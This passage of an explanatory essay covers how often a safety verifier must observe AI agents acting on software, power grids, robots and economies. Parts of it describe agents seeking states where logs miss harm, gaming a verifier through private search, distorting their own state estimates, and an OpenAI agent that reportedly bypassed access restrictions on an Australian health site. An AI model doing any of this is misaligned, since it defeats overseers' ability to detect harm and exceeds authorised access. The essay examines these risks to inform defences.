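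The limit can be wrong before that point. If C is true, the real risk is 0.9, but the calculated limit is only 0.2. More data would eventually correct this, but we can't tell from the theorem how much is enough. A verifier's readings also aren't independent, because each state of the world depends on the last. Bengio and colleagues derive other limits for such data, but these hold only with some probability, and raising that probability generally makes the limit looser.

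They also describe how an agent could defeat the calculation. If the system records harm through a sensor or a written log, the agent could seek out unusual states in which harm occurs but the record shows none. The data would then make dangerous theories look less likely.

Normal readings from the leaking oil tank can't distinguish a leak from higher use by the boiler, so the convergence theorem doesn't cover this case. The cautious rule still gives a sensible answer if someone asks whether the tank will lose oil with the boiler off. The theory without a leak predicts no loss, so its product is zero, and the rule chooses the theory with a leak. However, if no theory on the list includes a leak, the calculated risk is zero.

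## Observation limits when AI agents act: software, power grids, robots and society

The longest safe gap between observations depends on how fast errors grow and how late the readings arrive, and both vary greatly with what an AI system acts on. A program can read a file in a millisecond, while the first estimate of how many jobs a country added in a month arrives weeks afterwards and is often wrong.

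### Four settings compared

The values in this table are typical, and individual systems can differ from them several times over.

| Setting | How fast it can change | Observation interval | Latency | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software environment | Milliseconds | Whenever the agent asks | Milliseconds to read, then seconds while a language model decides | Exact, but only for what the agent may read |
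| Power grid | Fractions of a second for a fault, minutes for demand | 30 to 60 readings a second from phasor measurement units; 2 to 10 seconds for control-room telemetry; 1 to 5 minutes for the state estimator | Under a second to several minutes | Good for the high-voltage network, poor for local lines and rooftop solar |
| Robot's surroundings | Tenths of a second | About 30 camera images a second | Tenths of a second, or more with a large model | Whatever is in view |
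| National economy | Days in a crisis, months otherwise | A month for jobs and prices, a quarter for output | Two to four weeks, then revisions for months or years | Mostly samples of firms and households |

Ordinary grid telemetry collects readings from one station at a time, so a single set can mix values taken several seconds apart. A *phasor measurement unit* records the size and timing of the voltage wave at one point, with a time stamp from navigation satellites, so engineers can compare distant points at the same instant. The state estimator, the kind of program that failed in the 2003 blackout, is fast enough to follow demand but far too slow to respond to faults. Automatic relays handle faults by disconnecting a line within about a tenth of a second, without using a model of the whole network. A verifier for a grid would need a similar local backup policy.

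A robot's observations are usually limited more by processing delays and hidden objects than by the camera itself. A person walking at 1.5 metres per second moves 5 cm between two images, but 75 cm while a model spends half a second choosing the next movement. A higher frame rate doesn't shorten that delay or reveal what is behind a door. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of both problems together. A robot loses track of a hidden obstacle, its model predicts a clear path, and the delay in carrying out the next command leaves too little time to stop.

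Economic readings arrive late and change after publication. In July 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that the economy had added 147,000 jobs in June. In August it cut that estimate to 14,000, and in September it revised it to a loss of 13,000. The survey counts jobs in the pay period that includes the 12th of the month, and the results appear about three weeks later. A decision made on the 13th can miss that period, so its effect may not show up for about seven weeks. An AI agent that made 1,000 decisions a day would have made about 50,000 by then, and the national total would not show which of them had an effect.

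### Exact readings that go stale

An agent can usually read a calendar or an account balance exactly, so it hardly needs a Kalman filter for software. But the state can change between the reading and the action. Security researchers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* problem, and the AWS outage of October 2025 was an example.

*Mind the Gap* (2025) examines tasks for language-model agents in simulated banking, messaging, travel and office software. It counts a task as vulnerable if an early step reads information and a later step relies on that information being unchanged. The change can come from any outside process, so a colleague who moves a meeting between the two steps can cause the same error as an attacker.

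Agents that operate a web browser have a particularly long gap between observing and acting, which *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) attributes to the time the language model needs to interpret a page and choose an action. The page can change in the meantime, and the click lands on whatever is there by then. The browser treats that click like any other input, so the agent cannot check the page and click in a single step. The paper proposes checking for relevant changes immediately before acting, which reduces the risk of acting on a changed page but doesn't remove it.

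Suppose a record changes at random once an hour on average, and the agent acts 10 seconds after reading it. The chance that the record changes in between is about 0.3 per cent. Over 1,000 such actions, the chance that at least one relies on outdated information is 94 per cent. Checking the record again 50 milliseconds before each action lowers that chance to 1.4 per cent. An attacker who can time a change to fall within those 50 milliseconds can still make the agent act on outdated information.

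Many databases can close the gap completely by accepting a write only if the record still has the version number that the agent read. A verifier's approval could likewise expire when a record changes, but only on systems that support conditional writes, and only for records that the verifier knew to include.

### How long it took to notice

Unexpected effects can go undetected for weeks even when a verifier can quickly access the records it chooses to check. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending got around access restrictions on the Australian Medicare statistics website and opened non-public files. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026), OpenAI discovered this 54 days later, on 11 August, while investigating misaligned activity by its models. It notified the agency responsible for the site on 10 September, 84 days after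 the incident, by writing to a public mailbox. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's own systems had failed to detect the breach.

OpenAI presumably had records of what the agent did, since a later review found the breach. If so, the breach went unnoticed for most of the 54 days because nobody had examined those records, and a faster sensor would not have helped. In late September it was also still unclear whether the agent had affected three other Australian systems.

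Anadolu Agency reported that on 30 July Anthropic disclosed breaches from misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. The disclosure came three to four months after the earliest evaluations, though Anthropic may have detected the breaches sooner. Public reports cover only incidents that somebody found, so the typical delay could be longer than these cases suggest.

Delays like these would rule out most approvals that depend on noticing side effects in other people's systems. In the earlier example of the interval formula, the proof could tolerate an error 16 times the initial one. A latency of 54 days would use up that whole margin if errors doubled every 13.5 days or faster.

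### Controlling a chaotic flow with three sensors

Several research groups have applied the cycle of forecast and correction to the models that AI agents use. In *Data-assimilated model-informed reinforcement learning*, Ozan, Nóvoa and colleagues (2025) trained a controller to calm a simulated chaotic flow governed by the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a simple description of flame fronts and liquid films. In reinforcement learning, a controller improves by trial and error and normally needs the full state. Here it received an estimate from a 50-member ensemble Kalman filter, which used readings every 10 time steps to correct an imperfect model. In the uncontrolled flow, an error takes about 500 steps to grow by a factor of 2.7, so it grows by only about 2 per cent on average between readings.

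Without the filter, the controller failed with fewer than eight sensors. Sensor noise of 10 per cent badly disrupted its training even when it could observe all 64 points. With the filter and the same level of noise, three sensors gave results comparable to complete, noise-free observation. This was true for both a simplified physics model and a learned network. The most chaotic flow needed more sensor data and an ensemble of 200.

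The experiment was easier than a real application because the flow and the sensor readings were simulated, and the network was trained on complete data, which a real system with three sensors would not have.

### Correcting a robot's predictions

An, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback World Model Enables Precise Guidance of Diffusion Policy*, use each new observation to correct the model's next prediction. After every step, their method compares what happened with what the model expected, and carries part of the difference forward. For a single variable, the correction c follows

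c(t+1) = (1 − g) c(t) + g d(t),

where d(t) is the model's error at step t and g is a gain between 0 and 1. Suppose the model always predicts that a robot's hand will stop 10 mm short of where it really stops. With g = 0.5, the correction grows from 0 to 5, 7.5 and 8.75 mm, so the remaining error falls from 10 mm to 5, 2.5 and 1.25. The model's own parameters stay the same.

An and colleagues prove that the error in the next prediction shrinks to zero if d stays bounded and settles to a constant. A robot's errors may not settle, because its motion changes abruptly when it grips or hits something. If the 10 mm error reversed direction, the old correction would make the next prediction 20 mm wrong, twice the error with no correction. The next two errors would be 10 mm and 5 mm.

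The simulated tests fit this pattern. Feedback reduced squared prediction error by 48 per cent under unusual lighting and 42 per cent with unfamiliar backgrounds, both of which probably cause fairly steady errors. It reduced the error by only 7 per cent with sensor noise.

When a real robot arm started from unfamiliar positions, its successes in 20 attempts rose from 8 to 16 at putting a peach in a box and from 4 to 14 at opening a drawer. These gains reflect both the feedback and a second change, which gives more weight to the parts of the prediction that the robot's actions can affect. In three simulated tasks, feedback alone raised the success rate by 4, 20 and 5 percentage points, and the weighting added another 6, 6 and 4.

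Robot behaviour improved in these results, but the drawer still stayed shut in 6 of 20 attempts, which is far from the reliability that a safety proof needs. The corrected predictions steer the robot towards outcomes like those in expert demonstrations, but they don't block any actions.

*Drift-Resistant Navigation World Model with Anchored Epipolar Guidance* reduces drift without any new observations. Its model first predicts a few distant future images, called anchors, directly from the last real images, then fills in the images between them. This avoids feeding every flawed prediction into the next. On one dataset, a measure of how different the predicted images look from the real ones rose from 0.103 after one second to 0.263 after 16 seconds. For a standard model, it rose from 0.125 to 0.360. The new model was better throughout, but its error still grew by a factor of 2.6, compared with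 2.9 for the standard model. Better images also led to somewhat better routes, with the average path error falling by between 1 and 13 per cent in four tests.

The anchors are also predictions, so they cannot correct the model as observations can. If a pedestrian steps into the robot's path after the last real image, the anchors will not show it.

### Checking simulated research against real runs

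Developers may simulate most tests when running them all for real would take too many resources. Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) trained AI agents to solve machine-learning problems, which normally means running every proposed solution on real hardware to score it. They replaced most of these runs with scores predicted by a language model and ran only about 10 per cent of the groups of solutions.

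The real runs correct the predictions in two ways. A curve fitted to pairs of predicted and real scores converts each new prediction into the real score it usually corresponds to. Training also gives real runs more weight than predicted ones, and increases that weight when the predictions become less accurate. The next table shows the agents' average percentile on the leaderboards of competitions they had not trained on.

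| Training scores | Smaller agent | Computing time | Larger agent | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real runs only | 15.2 | 883 GPU-hours | 18.8 | 1,174 GPU-hours |
| Predictions only | 12.9 | 269 GPU-hours | 16.1 | 330 GPU-hours |
| Corrected predictions | 16.4 | 286 GPU-hours | 21.6 | 349 GPU-hours |

The correction mattered more than the real runs. When Yang and colleagues mixed the same real and predicted scores without correction, the agents reached only 13.5 and 16.8. In their theory, this happens because a systematic error in the predicted scores leaves a gap to the best possible performance that no amount of training removes. Under the theory's assumptions, continual correction shrinks that gap towards zero.

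The curve corrects scores only on average, though. Suppose ten solutions have a predicted score of 0.9. Nine really score 0.9, but the tenth exploits a flaw in the predictor and really scores 0.1. The curve converts all ten predictions to 0.82, so the tenth solution still gets the same score as the others. Rare faults also take longer to show up in real runs. If a fault affects one group in 1,000 and a tenth of groups are run for real, it appears in a real run only about once in 10,000 groups.

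None of these four methods guarantees that a particular action is safe. Their results are averages over tests, and any proofs concern long-run convergence. They do not bound the model's error for an action that nobody has tried, which is the case a verifier most needs to judge.

### Agents can move to where the model is wrong

An AI agent uses a model's predictions to choose its actions, and those actions can lead to states in which the model is unreliable. ECMWF's weather forecasts don't create this problem because the atmosphere doesn't respond to them.

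This happened in the chaotic-flow experiment, where the network was trained on flows under random control signals and predicted those well. As the controller learned to calm the flow, the system moved towards rest, a state missing from the training data. When Ozan and colleagues then ran the network without corrections, its predictions stayed accurate for a shorter time.

They attribute this to unfamiliar dynamics, but faster error growth may also contribute. In the equation, a small wave of length 2π/κ near rest grows at the rate κ² − κ⁴. The fastest-growing wave that fits their system has κ of about 0.57, which gives a rate of 0.22 per unit of time. Errors in the uncontrolled flow grow at an average rate of 0.04, about a fifth as fast, so even a perfect model would lose accuracy sooner near rest. The filter's readings were frequent enough to cope with this, but a verifier that set its observation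 interval from records of the uncontrolled flow would have made it about five times too long.

Searching through many possible actions adds the problem of model exploitation, which Wang and colleagues also warn about. Suppose a verifier wrongly passes 1 per cent of unsafe actions, and its errors are independent. An AI system that keeps submitting different unsafe actions has a 63 per cent chance of getting one approved within 100 attempts, and 99 per cent within 500. The verifier can limit the number of attempts, but an AI system with its own copy of the world model can search in private and submit only an action that will pass.

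Keeping the verifier's model separate from the agent's would make this harder. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, the agent's training started from the same language model that predicted the scores. That rules out hidden help from a stronger model, but the two probably share some blind spots as a result.

### Actions can change the measurement

An action can also change what the instruments read or what their readings mean, which in the filter's terms changes the observation operator. Unemployment statistics normally count only people who are looking for work. A policy that made jobless people give up looking would lower the unemployment rate without creating a job, and a verifier that relied on the rate would conclude that the policy had worked.

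Good control can also hide changes. If an AI agent opens a window in a room with a working thermostat, the thermometer may still read 20 degrees, and the only sign is a higher fuel bill. A verifier that monitors only the temperature sees small innovations and has no reason to suspect its model.

In the flow experiment, the sensor noise was 10 per cent of the largest reading, so it shrank as the controller calmed the flow, and the readings became most precise when errors grew fastest. Real instruments usually have some noise that doesn't shrink, and with them three sensors might not be enough to keep the flow at rest.

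Training can also reward an agent for distorting its own state estimate. Ozan and colleagues calculated the controller's reward from the filter's estimate because the true state would be unavailable in practice. The estimate closely matched the true state in their tests, but in general a controller trained this way can earn the same reward by making the estimate look calm as by calming the flow. Bengio and colleagues raise a similar concern about agents that seek out harms that don't appear in the records. An instrument or log that the agent cannot influence reduces this risk, but somebody has to check that the agent has no access to it.

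### The applications ARIA looked for first

In the original thesis for ARIA, Dalrymple tried to avoid many of these problems through the choice of early applications. The criteria ruled out fields that are hard to measure, too sensitive to initial conditions, or without a solid scientific consensus. An application's main difficulty was supposed to be the number of moving parts or, less preferably, the amount of computation. Each application also needed versions of every size, from almost trivial to beyond present methods, and an existing controller or forecast for comparison.

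The thesis's list of candidates applied these criteria loosely. Managing stock in a supply chain fits them well, and so does matching electricity supply to demand. But the list also included infectious diseases, although many infections go unrecorded, and weather prediction, the standard example of sensitivity to initial conditions. (A forecast for tomorrow might still qualify where one for two weeks ahead would not.)

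Another candidate was keeping grid models up to date as households install solar panels. The main difficulty is observation. A panel missing from the model looks to a grid operator like lower demand, and when a cloud passes over, demand seems to jump.

### Which limits to accept

More sensors help most where the problem is coverage, as with local power lines or a robot's blind spots, and less where the data exist but nobody interprets them correctly. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports on a benchmark in which vision-language models judge whether a robot completed its task. The best of 13 models achieved a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing would give 0.5. In a separate analysis of failed attempts, about a quarter involved a success test that contradicted the robot's instructions or added a condition missing from them, which extra cameras would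 not fix.

Taking fewer actions per observation needs no new equipment, but it slows the agent down. An agent that takes one second per action and then waits 4 seconds for fresh telemetry manages 12 actions a minute instead of 60. If it waits 3 minutes for a state estimator, it manages about 20 an hour. If it had to wait for employment figures to reflect each decision, it could act only about seven times a year.

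Late detection is less harmful if the action can still be reversed when it is detected. A company that keeps backups for 30 days cannot use them to restore a file if it discovers the damage after 54 days. Some effects, such as the disclosure of confidential data, can't be reversed at all. A verifier would have to judge in advance whether each action is reversible, and for an action with side effects in other systems, that means predicting whether those effects can be reversed too.

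A narrower domain has fewer variables to observe and makes the world model easier to test, but the verifier then has to reject many useful tasks. It also has to monitor the boundary of the domain, since an agent with internet access can affect systems that the model leaves out.

The best combination depends on the setting. In software, conditional writes and long-lived backups need few resources and address much of the risk if the agent cannot reach outside systems. On a grid, a verifier could approve changes that take effect over minutes and leave faults to the relays. A robot can slow down when its view is blocked, giving its sensors more time per metre travelled. For a national economy, no affordable number of sensors would let a verifier check thousands of decisions a day. A trial in one region, with similar regions for comparison, would limit the damage from a bad decision, but its results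 would take months.
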